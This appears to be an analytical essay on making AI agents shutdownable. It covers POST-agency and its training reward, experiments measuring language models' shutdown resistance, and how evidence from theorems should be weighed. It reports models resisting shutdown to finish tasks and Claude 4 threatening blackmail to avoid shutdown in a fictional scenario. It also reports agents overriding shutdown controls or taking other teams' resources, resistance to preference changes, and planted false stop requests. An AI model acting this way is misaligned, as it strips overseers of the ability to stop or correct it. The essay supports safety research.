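*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents directly to have the right attitude to shutdown. An agent should have preferences only between same-length trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is one complete run of the agent, from start to shutdown. It prefers a productive ten-minute run to a wasted one, but has no preference between any ten-minute run and any hour-long run.

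In this work, "no preference" means that the agent chooses between the two at random. It is the kind of preferential gap that Thornley distinguished from indifference, so making the hour-long run slightly better doesn't make the agent prefer it. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, point out that the theorems predicting trouble with shutdown all assume complete preferences, which never leave such gaps. The theorems therefore don't apply to an agent that satisfies POST.

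An agent in the real world usually can't pick the length of its run and can only make some lengths more likely. Thornley proves that POST and some further conditions imply a principle called Neutrality+. Under this principle, when two options leave the same lengths possible, the agent adds up how well each option would do at each length, without weighting by how likely each length is.

Suppose a cleaning robot will probably shut down at noon but has a 10 percent chance of running until evening. It expects to clean two rooms by noon or four by evening. If it spent time interfering with the shutdown, it would clean one fewer room in either case, but its chance of running until evening would rise to 90 percent.

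| | Shut down at noon | Shut down in the evening | Expected rooms | Sum used by the neutral robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the shutdown alone | 2 | 4 | 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.2 | 6 |
| Interferes | 1 | 3 | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.8 | 4 |

Unlike a robot that maximizes the expected number of rooms, the neutral robot doesn't interfere. It behaves as if it were certain that it couldn't affect when it shuts down, so it won't give anything up to try. If it could interfere without giving anything up, both sums would be 6, and the principle wouldn't determine whether it interferes.

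Thornley and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, introduced a reward function for training such agents. The agent plays the same small game many times in a row. In the i-th run, it earns

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

for collecting a coin of value c. Here a is the number of earlier runs in which it chose the present length, k is the number of lengths available, m is the most that it could collect at this length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

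With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, after ten short runs an agent's next reward is multiplied by 0.59 if the run is short and by 1.69 if it is long. The agent can't remember its earlier runs, so it can't alternate between lengths, and the best it can do is choose each length half the time. Dividing by m ensures that a perfect short run earns as much as a perfect long one. Thornley and colleagues proved that any policy that maximizes expected reward over more than one run is as neutral as possible about length and collects as much as possible at each length.

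A proof about the best policy doesn't show that training will find it. Cullen and colleagues therefore trained agents in gridworlds of up to 5 × 5 squares, with walls, coins and a button that delayed shutdown. They trained the agents on 976 gridworlds using two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and ran the final test on another 200 with new designs. They compared these agents with ones that simply earned the value of each coin.

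| Agent | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, new reward | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, new reward | 0.742 | 0.769 |

Usefulness is the fraction of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it chose. Neutrality measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices between lengths, from 0 if it always chooses the same length to 1 if it chooses each of two lengths half the time. In a single gridworld, a score of 0.75 would mean choosing one length about 79 percent of the time, so these agents were some way from neutral.

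The ordinary agents were more useful in the gridworlds they had trained on, but the neutral ones did better in new gridworlds. Cullen and colleagues hadn't expected this, and they suspect that acting at random kept the neutral agents from memorizing particular layouts. Repeating each game 32 times didn't slow training much, since the neutral agents had overtaken the ordinary ones on the test within 10 million steps.

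They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on 400 written versions of the coin game. On 1,000 new ones, it always picked the best option for the length it chose, with a neutrality of 0.966. The researchers then offered this model and one trained with the ordinary reward a way to run longer by influencing a human overseer. Across 100 prompts, the ordinary model accepted 91 percent of the time and the neutral model 47 percent. That is a large difference, but a model that had learned to answer at random would also accept about 50 percent of the time.

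A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* has a better test. The researchers trained two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 prompts and tested them on kinds of tasks that the training did not include. In one test, the models could give something up to make a longer run more likely, much like the cleaning robot. The training prompts contained no such gambles.

| | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
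|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown, before training | 0.620 | 0.418 |
| After training | 0.297 | 0.227 |
| Prompts where influencing shutdown was the likeliest answer, before | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| After | 0.6% | 0.0% |

Random answers would have moved both averages toward 0.5, but Qwen's average went well past 0.5 and Llama's moved further away from it. This supports Thornley's prediction that training in the simple case would carry over to uncertain ones. But a fully neutral agent would never accept worse results to influence its shutdown, and the trained models still gave the answer that did so a probability between a fifth and a third. When influencing shutdown improved the results at every length, Qwen favored it, as the theory predicts. Llama was reluctant even then, so it had learned a broader aversion than the researchers intended. All of these figures are probabilities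 of choosing a labeled answer, and no model was running a real task.

The method also leaves a gap that Soares and colleagues found in utility indifference: it may not constrain the agents that an agent builds. A reply in the online discussion of the work concedes that POST alone doesn't guarantee against this, since an agent could create helpers if that improved its results at every length. The reply gives two reasons for hope. Exact copies of a neutral agent would also be neutral, and people would probably notice a neutral agent's helpers because it wouldn't use resources to hide them just to run longer.

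### What neutrality costs

Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone with a bad argument for not paying taxes. This person reasons that they will either go to jail or not, and that they would rather have kept the money in both cases, so they shouldn't pay. They overlook that paying affects whether they go to jail. Similarly, a neutral agent does as well as it can at each run length but ignores its ability to bring about a better length. If a long run offers 100 points and a short one offers 2, an ordinary agent always chooses the long run and gets 100, while a neutral agent that splits its choices evenly averages 51.

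Thorstad observes that putting more coins behind the button can make the loss as large as one likes, which is true of the loss in points. As a share of what the ordinary agent earns, however, the loss stays below half when there are two possible run lengths, because the neutral agent still makes the long run half the time. With ten lengths, of which only the longest yields any points, the neutral agent would lose nine-tenths.

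Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the expected number of coins would be closer to what people ordinarily mean by usefulness, but they write that an agent would have to prefer longer runs to score well on it. The score of 0.742 in the gridworlds therefore doesn't include this part of the safety tax.

They answer that the tax should be smaller outside the gridworlds. Where people decide when an agent shuts down, a neutral agent takes its likely running times as given and works as well as it can within them, so it loses nothing by leaving the decision to people. It loses something only when its work requires it to keep itself running. If an empty battery counts as a shutdown, for example, the cleaning robot would have no reason to stop cleaning and recharge. Thornley argues that neutral agents can still be useful in the ordinary sense, but Cullen and colleagues have left testing this to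 later experiments.

Whether the safety benefit justifies the loss in performance depends on how likely the ordinary agent is to resist shutdown. Thorstad thinks researchers have overestimated that likelihood and so may be giving up performance for little benefit. Thornley intends POST as a backstop in case other training leaves an agent with bad goals. He expects POST to be easier to instill than good goals, because developers can see how long an agent ran and so can always reward it correctly. Nobody has yet compared how reliably POST and good goals persist in unfamiliar situations.

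### Shutdown tests on language models

The most widely discussed experiment is by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026). As Thorstad recounts it, they gave thirteen leading models a series of math problems and told each model partway through that asking for the next problem would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs.

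These rates depended heavily on the instructions. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67 percent when they added that it should comply even if this interrupted its task. It fell to 2 percent when they told it to put shutdown above every other instruction.

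In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda read the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote out in the same test and concluded that it resisted shutdown because it was trying to finish what it took to be its main job. The resistance vanished when they made clear that complying with shutdown came first. According to Thorstad, it also vanished in three leading models when the team explained how to comply, and even when the stated reason for the shutdown was that a more capable system would replace the model.

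This is good evidence against a drive to survive, but the failure proofs never assumed one. The agents in those proofs stay on because being off would keep them from earning reward, and a model that keeps working to finish its math problems fits that description fairly well. More reassuringly, one clear sentence usually took priority over the task, whereas the agents in the theorems have fixed goals that no sentence can change.

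The math test's results are harder to interpret because a model can't be sure that an order to stop comes from someone entitled to give it. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) addressed this by letting models check a digital signature. They took records of an AI agent partway through a job, inserted a request to stop, and observed what the model did next. The jobs came from SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in software), Terminal-Bench 2 (working at a computer's command line) and SWE-chat (recorded sessions with human developers). They ran 63,000 tests across seven models, 150 jobs, six wordings of the request and ten points of interruption.

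Models failed to comply in 0.8 percent of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6 percent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 percent on SWE-chat. Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller set of tests without the signature system, and another in which they hid a false request to stop in a file or database result that the model read while working. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench.

| Model | Didn't comply, signature available | Didn't comply, no signature | Stopped for a false request |
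|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without signatures, a low rate of resistance is not clearly a good sign. Gemini rarely ignored a genuine request but also stopped for most of the false ones, which would let anyone who can plant a line of text halt its work. Fable 5 was hard to fool but ignored nearly a quarter of the genuine requests. This problem doesn't arise in the off-switch game, because the robot knows its owner is deciding. The signature system reduced the problem considerably, but it also explicitly told the models how to respond to a shutdown request, so the signatures may not explain all of the improvement.

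Some failures had causes other than doubt about the sender. In 61 percent of the failures on SWE-chat, the model had already checked the signature and found it genuine. Some models wrote that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek's failure rate rose from 1.6 percent near the start of a job to 6.1 percent near the end. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen's fell from 21.6 to 2.9 percent, mostly because it found fewer of the later requests suspicious. The wording of the request also mattered, as Qwen disregarded 18.2 percent of plain orders to stop on SWE-chat, compared with 6.1 percent of all requests.

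Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, studied a wider range of behavior. They built seven office-like computing tasks, each with an approved procedure and a shortcut, such as using another team's budget or overriding shutdown controls. They ran ten models three times on each task under each of eight conditions, for 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 percent. Not all of these runs involved disobedience, because the rules allowed the shortcut in two of the conditions.

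Two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of the cases. They took the shortcut in roughly 17 percent of their runs, compared with roughly 2 percent for the other eight models. Three of the seven tasks accounted for 85 percent of the cases. Blocking the approved procedure, so that only the shortcut would complete the task, had the largest effect, raising the rate by 15.7 percentage points. Telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect. The models thus behaved somewhat like the agents in the failure results, taking control of resources or of their own shutdown mainly when they needed it to succeed. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that this behavior need not involve strategic planning against people.

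### From possible to frequent

A possibility result doesn't establish how often a behavior occurs, but these experiments measured how often models accepted shutdown and how often they avoided it. They refute the idea that instruction-following models accept shutdown automatically, though they also show that such models usually do accept it. If training were equally likely to select any goal that fits the training data, an agent in an unfamiliar situation with just one recurrent alternative would avoid shutdown at least half the time. With a signature available, the seven models nearly always stopped. That doesn't contradict Krakovna and Kramár's proof, because the models had learned to follow instructions long before the test, so the situation wasn't wholly unfamiliar. It does count against using their result to predict what current language models will do.

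A measured failure rate applies to a particular set of tests. Four models complied in all 3,000 of their tests on SWE-chat. If those tests were independent, one could be 95 percent confident that each model's true failure rate was below 0.1 percent. But the tests came from only 50 recorded sessions, and a model that complies at one point in a session will probably comply at the next. If each session counts as a single test, the data rule out only failure rates above about 6 percent. Even a rate of 0.1 percent may be too high, because it would mean a thousand failures in a million requests to stop.

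More capable systems may not behave like the ones researchers have tested, and there is no clear trend to extrapolate. In the math test, the three most capable models resisted most. Davaripour (2026), in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, reports that when Ethan Perez and colleagues (2023) gave models questionnaires, larger models stated a stronger wish to preserve their goals, and models with more training on human feedback showed more avoidance of shutdown. In *ShutdownMod*, however, Qwen, a model of modest size, had the highest rate on Terminal-Bench. Davaripour also tried to correct a very small model by adjusting its internal activity, but this changed its answer in only two of 192 presentations of new shutdown scenarios.

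The tests also gave the models little to gain by resisting. A model that ignores a request to stop fixing software only gets to finish the repair. The failure results concern agents that plan far ahead and could achieve much more by staying on, and nobody has tested models with such prospects. As Thorstad stresses, the models in the math test also had no reason to think that continuing would hurt anyone, so their resistance doesn't show that they would continue after a warning of catastrophe.

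Finally, a capable model may behave better because it recognizes that it is being tested. Biyani and colleagues had other models judge how much their tests looked like tests. Those built from real developers' sessions were significantly harder to recognize than those built from benchmarks.

Repeating such tests on each new model would reveal a gradual change in behavior, unless a model complied because it recognized the tests.

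## When unequal standards are justified

The evidential weight of a result is how far it should change someone's beliefs, while the threshold for action is how probable something must be before it makes sense to act on it. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance that a model behaves well only because it recognizes tests would hardly change anyone's expectations, but it might be a good reason not to release the model. Someone who seems to hold safety proofs to a higher standard than failure proofs may be misjudging their evidential weight, or may simply be applying a strict threshold for action.

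### How far a theorem should change beliefs

The usual measure of evidential weight is the likelihood ratio. To compare two hypotheses, one divides the probability of seeing the evidence if the first is true by the probability of seeing it if the second is true. Then

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

A ratio of 1 leaves the odds as they were, and the further the ratio is from 1, the stronger the evidence.

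Suppose that building safe and capable agents is either easy or hard, and that someone publishes a theorem in which an agent accepts shutdown. A skilled mathematician who is free to choose any assumptions can nearly always find some that lead to a desired conclusion, so such a theorem might appear with probability 0.95 if the problem is easy and 0.93 if it is hard. (All the probabilities in this example are invented for illustration.) The ratio is about 1.02, so the theorem would raise the probability that the problem is easy from 50 percent to about 50.5 percent. A theorem in which an agent resists shutdown is equally weak evidence if its assumptions were chosen as freely. Readers can learn more from which assumptions a proof needed than from the fact that it exists.

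Suppose researchers spend years looking for a safety result that relies only on weak assumptions, which real systems would probably satisfy. Their probability of success is 0.7 if the problem is easy and 0.2 if it is hard. The likelihood ratio of easy to hard is then 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 for success and 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 for failure.

| Probability that the problem is easy, before the search | After success | After failure |
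|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16% | 2% |
| 50% | 78% | 27% |
| 90% | 97% | 77% |

People in the top and bottom rows still disagree strongly after a success, but neither group has applied a double standard, because both multiplied their odds by 3.5. A person in the top row would be applying a double standard if they also dismissed the proof because they think safe agents are unlikely, since that would count the same belief twice.

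Anyone who treats a failed search as evidence that a problem is hard must treat a successful one as evidence that it is easy, although the two need not be equally strong evidence. Suppose a few people search for a short time and would succeed with probability 0.2 if the problem is easy and 0.05 if it is hard. If the problem was initially thought 50 percent likely to be easy, success would raise that probability to 80 percent, but failure would lower it only to 46 percent, because such a small effort would probably have failed in either case.

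### How much evidence to require before acting

Suppose a system brings a benefit B if all goes well, a catastrophe would cost 99B, and the probability of catastrophe is p. The expected gain from deploying the system is

(1 − p)B − 99pB = (1 − 100p)B,

which is positive only if p is below 1 percent.

A developer who starts out thinking the system is as likely as not to cause a catastrophe therefore needs safety evidence with a combined ratio of more than 99. One safety result with a ratio of 3.5 lowers the risk only to 22 percent. It takes four independent results of that strength to pass 99, since three give a combined ratio of only about 43 (3.5³). A colleague who wants to stop the release doesn't need a failure theorem, because the risk is already far above the threshold. The developer has given every proof its proper weight, though an outsider might see a bias against safety proofs.

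When the risk is close to the threshold, even a weak failure result can change the decision. If the developer estimates the risk at 0.5 percent, a failure result that multiplies the odds of catastrophe by 2.1 raises it to 1.04 percent, and the release is no longer worthwhile. This failure result is still weaker evidence than a safety result that divides the odds by 3.5.

Regulators of other dangerous technologies already use strict thresholds. Designers of nuclear reactors, for example, must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024), which cites this rule, proposes that AI developers should also have to show that they keep risks below limits set by a regulator. Its limits for AI, given only as examples, are 1 in 100,000 for systems escaping human control and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. By the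 formula above, a limit of 1 in 100,000 would be right if the harm from a catastrophe were 99,999 times as large as the benefit.

A safety theorem alone could hardly show that a system meets such a limit. Suppose a developer has a flawless proof, is 99 percent sure that its assumptions hold for the actual system, and thinks there is a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if they don't. The risk is 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000, which is a hundred times the limit of 1 in 100,000. To meet the limit, the developer would have to be 99.99 percent sure of the assumptions. Wasil and colleagues propose that regulators also consider how a model behaves, what happens inside it, and how developers trained it. They note that few formal guarantees of safety exist for the most advanced systems.

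A failure theorem can matter under the same limit even if it probably doesn't apply. If there is a 1 percent chance that a real system contains the mechanism the theorem describes, and a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if it does, the risk is again 1 in 1,000. That risk is a good reason to investigate the mechanism, but not to believe that the system contains it.

Precautions against disaster also take money and attention, and Thorstad places the burden of proof on people who want society to spend them. He argues that international concern about existential risk from AI needs "a correspondingly strong argument", and he lists some of what depends on it: a major bill in California, more than $600 million for a single institute that works on such risks, and the priority of poverty and global health compared with more speculative threats. His demand is compatible with that of Wasil and colleagues,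 who place the burden of proof on people who want to release a powerful system, because the two demands concern different actions.

But how strong the argument for an expensive precaution must be also depends on how much harm the precaution would prevent. A $600 million program that would eliminate a tenth of the risk of a disaster costing $10 trillion would break even if the probability of the disaster were 0.06 percent. An argument too weak to show that the disaster is likely could therefore justify the program. It would still have to support a figure like 0.06 percent rather than one in a billion, and Thorstad can reasonably ask whether the existing arguments do.

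### Thorstad's use of the off-switch theorem

Thorstad faults failure theorems for relying on assumptions that nobody has supported. He says the assumptions that would lead from Thornley's theorem to a catastrophe "would need to be formulated and defended". Yet he relies on a safety theorem when he argues that a request to shut down would change what an agent wants to do. He calls this "the lesson of one standard solution to the shutdown problem", referring to the assistance game behind the off-switch result. He cites Neth's objections in a footnote but doesn't discuss the demanding conditions under which that solution works.

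His best defense is that his opponents have to show that AI threatens humanity, while he only has to show that their theorems don't establish this. He therefore needs the off-switch theorem to provide only one model in which Thornley's assumptions hold and the agent still wants to shut down when asked, even if no real machine resembles that model. Similarly, a defense lawyer can point out that a neighbor also had a key without proving that the neighbor committed the burglary.

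This defense covers most of his argument. Thorstad also accepts that some leading AI systems may already resist shutdown in some situations, and he doesn't contest that some future ones probably will unless developers intervene. He describes an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor who planned to shut it down was having an affair, and threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor canceled the shutdown. But he disputes the further claim that AI agents would resist even when their actions would cause an existential catastrophe.

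In a few places, however, he goes beyond pointing out gaps. He predicts that after a request "many such agents will now be shutdown-seeking". He hasn't shown that many will heed such a request, although his opponents haven't shown that agents will disregard it either.

Thorstad also suggests that developers may be bearing an unnecessary safety tax. He is careful to say that a better understanding of shutdown resistance "can help us to assess whether this safety tax is worth paying", which is right. But advice about what to build has to meet a threshold for action, and the lack of a good argument that agents will resist shutdown doesn't establish that the risk is below 1 percent, let alone 1 in 100,000. A developer who wanted to avoid the tax would need positive evidence that ordinary agents accept shutdown.

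His treatment of experiments is slightly uneven too. When he discusses the math test in which three leading models often resisted shutdown, he warns against drawing broad conclusions from a single study. He then writes that most of the results for the twelve models other than Grok 4 "might well be interpreted as evidence against widespread shutdown-resistance". By his own rule, those results would also be weak evidence.

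Thorstad is therefore justified in treating the theorems unequally when he argues that others haven't proved their case, but not when he implies that agents will usually accept shutdown. That claim requires the off-switch theorem to describe real machines, so the theorem's assumptions need as much support as those of the other theorems.

### Soares and Yudkowsky on failed attempts

Soares and Yudkowsky seem to lean the other way. In *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they describe MIRI's search for an agent that would neither resist nor provoke the use of its shutdown button. MIRI held workshops for mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medalist, but "nobody came up with a really good ...". Soares and Yudkowsky see the difficulties they met in toy models as "suggestive of difficulties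 that will crop up in real life".

These failures may have influenced them a great deal. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a forum post that reprints parts of the supplement, quotes from memory a sentence that its writers later cut. In that version, the intuitions they gained from this work were "the real reason for our particularly strong confidence in this problem being hard".

They give proposed solutions less credit. The supplement presents a series of flawed ideas from an imaginary computer scientist, and rejects a further "clever idea" as equivalent to making the agent believe that nobody can press the button. They concede in a footnote that this describes only some of the ideas they have seen. The supplement doesn't discuss attempts that may have solved part of the problem. One is *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, which is meant to overcome the obstacles that MIRI encountered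 in nearly the same toy problem, including agents that build other agents. It doesn't claim to solve corrigibility as a whole. Another is a framework by Max Harms in which corrigibility is the agent's only goal, so that no other goal gives it a reason to resist. According to Robert Wilbin's summary of a podcast about the framework, Harms says that essentially no empirical work has tested it.

The best argument for giving proofs of failure more weight is an analogy with physics. Students first learn how a perfect sphere moves down a smooth slope without air resistance, and anyone who can't solve that exercise will have even more trouble with a real ball on a real hill. Soares and Yudkowsky write that "all the extra complications in the real world don't make the problem easier". If that is right, failure in a toy model is a bad sign for the real problem, while success leaves the complications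 unsolved. Engineers reason this way when they reject a bridge design that fails a simple calculation but don't approve every design that passes.

The argument depends on the toy problem being easier in every relevant way, but a simplification can also remove solutions. Someone who studied only frictionless roads, for example, would conclude that brakes can't stop a car. MIRI's toy agents maximize expected utility, which rules out the preferential gaps that Thornley's neutral agents have. One commenter on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* objected that building this theory of rationality into the toy model makes the problem "something between hard to reason about and unsolvable".

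Another commenter replied that expected utility theory is the best available theory of rational agents, and said that rejecting its predictions because it has exceptions would be like rejecting Newton's predictions because his theory of gravity isn't perfectly accurate. A third answered that physicists know when Newton's theory applies, whereas people, animals and language models routinely depart from expected utility theory, and nobody has a reliable rule for when they will. The third commenter's argument is more convincing, because even the best available theory can be too unreliable to support great confidence.

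How much a failed search shows also depends on how large the search was. Soares and Yudkowsky admit that researchers haven't exhausted the possibilities, and that the world has put far less effort into this problem than into string theory. A search that would probably have failed even if there were something to find gives only weak evidence, like the short search above that lowered a probability from 50 to 46 percent.

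Soares and Yudkowsky could answer that they learned more from how the ideas failed than from how many failed. In their view, the attempts showed that it is hard to damage an agent's ability to steer toward its goals in one place without damaging it elsewhere. A recurring cause is better evidence than a count of failures. But people who weren't at the workshops can't examine the pair's intuition, so they have good reason to give it less weight than Soares and Yudkowsky do. The post's author accepts that readers can reasonably remain unconvinced.

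The same author suggests that the book should have told readers they don't need such strong confidence to conclude that building superintelligence now is reckless. If the threshold is 1 percent, this is correct, because someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent should refuse just as firmly as someone who puts it at 95 percent. In that case, the failed workshops matter little to the decision, and critics who reject them as evidence haven't shown that going ahead would be safe.

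Soares and Yudkowsky are entitled to discount partial successes if these would be common even if the problem were hard. Suppose a proposal that meets some of the requirements would appear with probability 0.9 if the problem is easy and 0.7 if it is hard. One such proposal raises the probability that the problem is easy from 50 percent to only 56 percent. Four independent ones would raise it to 73 percent, but someone who dismisses each one as incomplete will miss their combined effect.

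The commenters also disagreed about experiments. The supplement cites a 2024 result in which Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, resisted changes to its preferences, and describes it as what well-informed people had long predicted. One commenter pointed to a follow-up study, which found that lack of ability mostly didn't explain why other models didn't behave this way. The commenter complained that pessimists welcome confirming cases but dismiss contrary ones by saying that their theory is only about superintelligence. If this is accurate, it is a double standard, because resistance in current models can support the theory only if its absence in equally capable models counts against it.

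Others defended the pessimists. One wrote that the behavior is some evidence if it appears at all in a fairly believable setting, and that further examples should change one's view only slightly. This is coherent, because when a theory predicts a behavior only in some models, seeing it can be informative even if not seeing it is only mildly so. Another argued that leading models recognize obviously artificial tests, so their behavior in those tests is no evidence of what they would do in a real situation. That objection would weaken the alarming results as much as the reassuring ones.

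### Why authors apply different standards

The clearest explanation, which also has the most direct evidence, is that authors are addressing different claims. Thorstad states explicitly which claim he is addressing, and most of the imbalance in his use of theorems follows from that. Soares and Yudkowsky want a design that keeps working in a superintelligent machine, so a proposal that solves part of a toy problem may be real progress and still fall far short of what they need.

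Authors also use results for different purposes. The security mindset and Christiano's method are for testing designs, not estimating risk, but it is easy to start using them to estimate risk too.

*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, a forum post, illustrates this risk unusually openly. It compares AI developers to shipbuilders who can test a cargo ship only on a lake. They can repair every leak they find and still not know how the ship will handle an ocean storm after ten years of wear. The author estimates the remaining danger by imagining flaws that every test would miss and that would cause trouble only later, and concludes that the intended corrigibility will almost certainly not survive. But the author admits that looking for flaws can make people overestimate risk by drawing their attention to very implausible ones. People can also underestimate risk by focusing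 on how the design is supposed to work and failing to imagine how else it could pass the tests. The author tries to correct for both errors by comparing the problem with other engineering tasks and with experience of how trained models generalize. This is direct evidence that looking for flaws and estimating risk can interfere with each other, though it doesn't show which error is larger.

Different starting beliefs must also explain some of the disagreement. Belrose and Pope put the probability of spontaneous scheming at about 0.1 percent, while Soares and Yudkowsky named their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A result with a likelihood ratio of 3.5 in favor of scheming would raise Belrose and Pope's estimate only to about 0.35 percent. But both pairs formed these views after considering a lot of evidence, so readers can't tell from their published positions what they first believed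 or whether they weighed the evidence evenly.

Selective publication could distort the evidence on both sides without anyone being unfair. Suppose ten teams independently make the long search described above, and journals publish only successes. The chance of at least one success is nearly 100 percent if the problem is easy and 89 percent if it is hard. A reader who sees a published success and knows how journals select papers should raise the probability that the problem is easy from 50 percent to only 53 percent, not 78. If the reader then learned that the other nine teams had failed, the problem would almost certainly be hard. The same arithmetic applies to proofs that agents can fail if researchers set aside the models in which agents behave well. We can't tell from published theorems how often this happens, because they don't include unpublished attempts. MIRI did report its failed searches,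 but those failures fit its view of the problem.

People on both sides also have motives to reason badly. Companies make money by releasing systems, and researchers who have warned of a danger for twenty years would be embarrassed if it turned out to be small. But having a motive doesn't show that it affected anyone's judgment. Uneven treatment of theorems is weak evidence of motivated reasoning, because different targets, jobs or starting beliefs would often lead to it too. A better test would be to have researchers rate how realistic a theorem's assumptions are, after telling half of them that the theorem proves safety and the other half that it proves danger. If people rated the same assumptions as more realistic when the conclusion suited them, different targets or jobs could not explain it.
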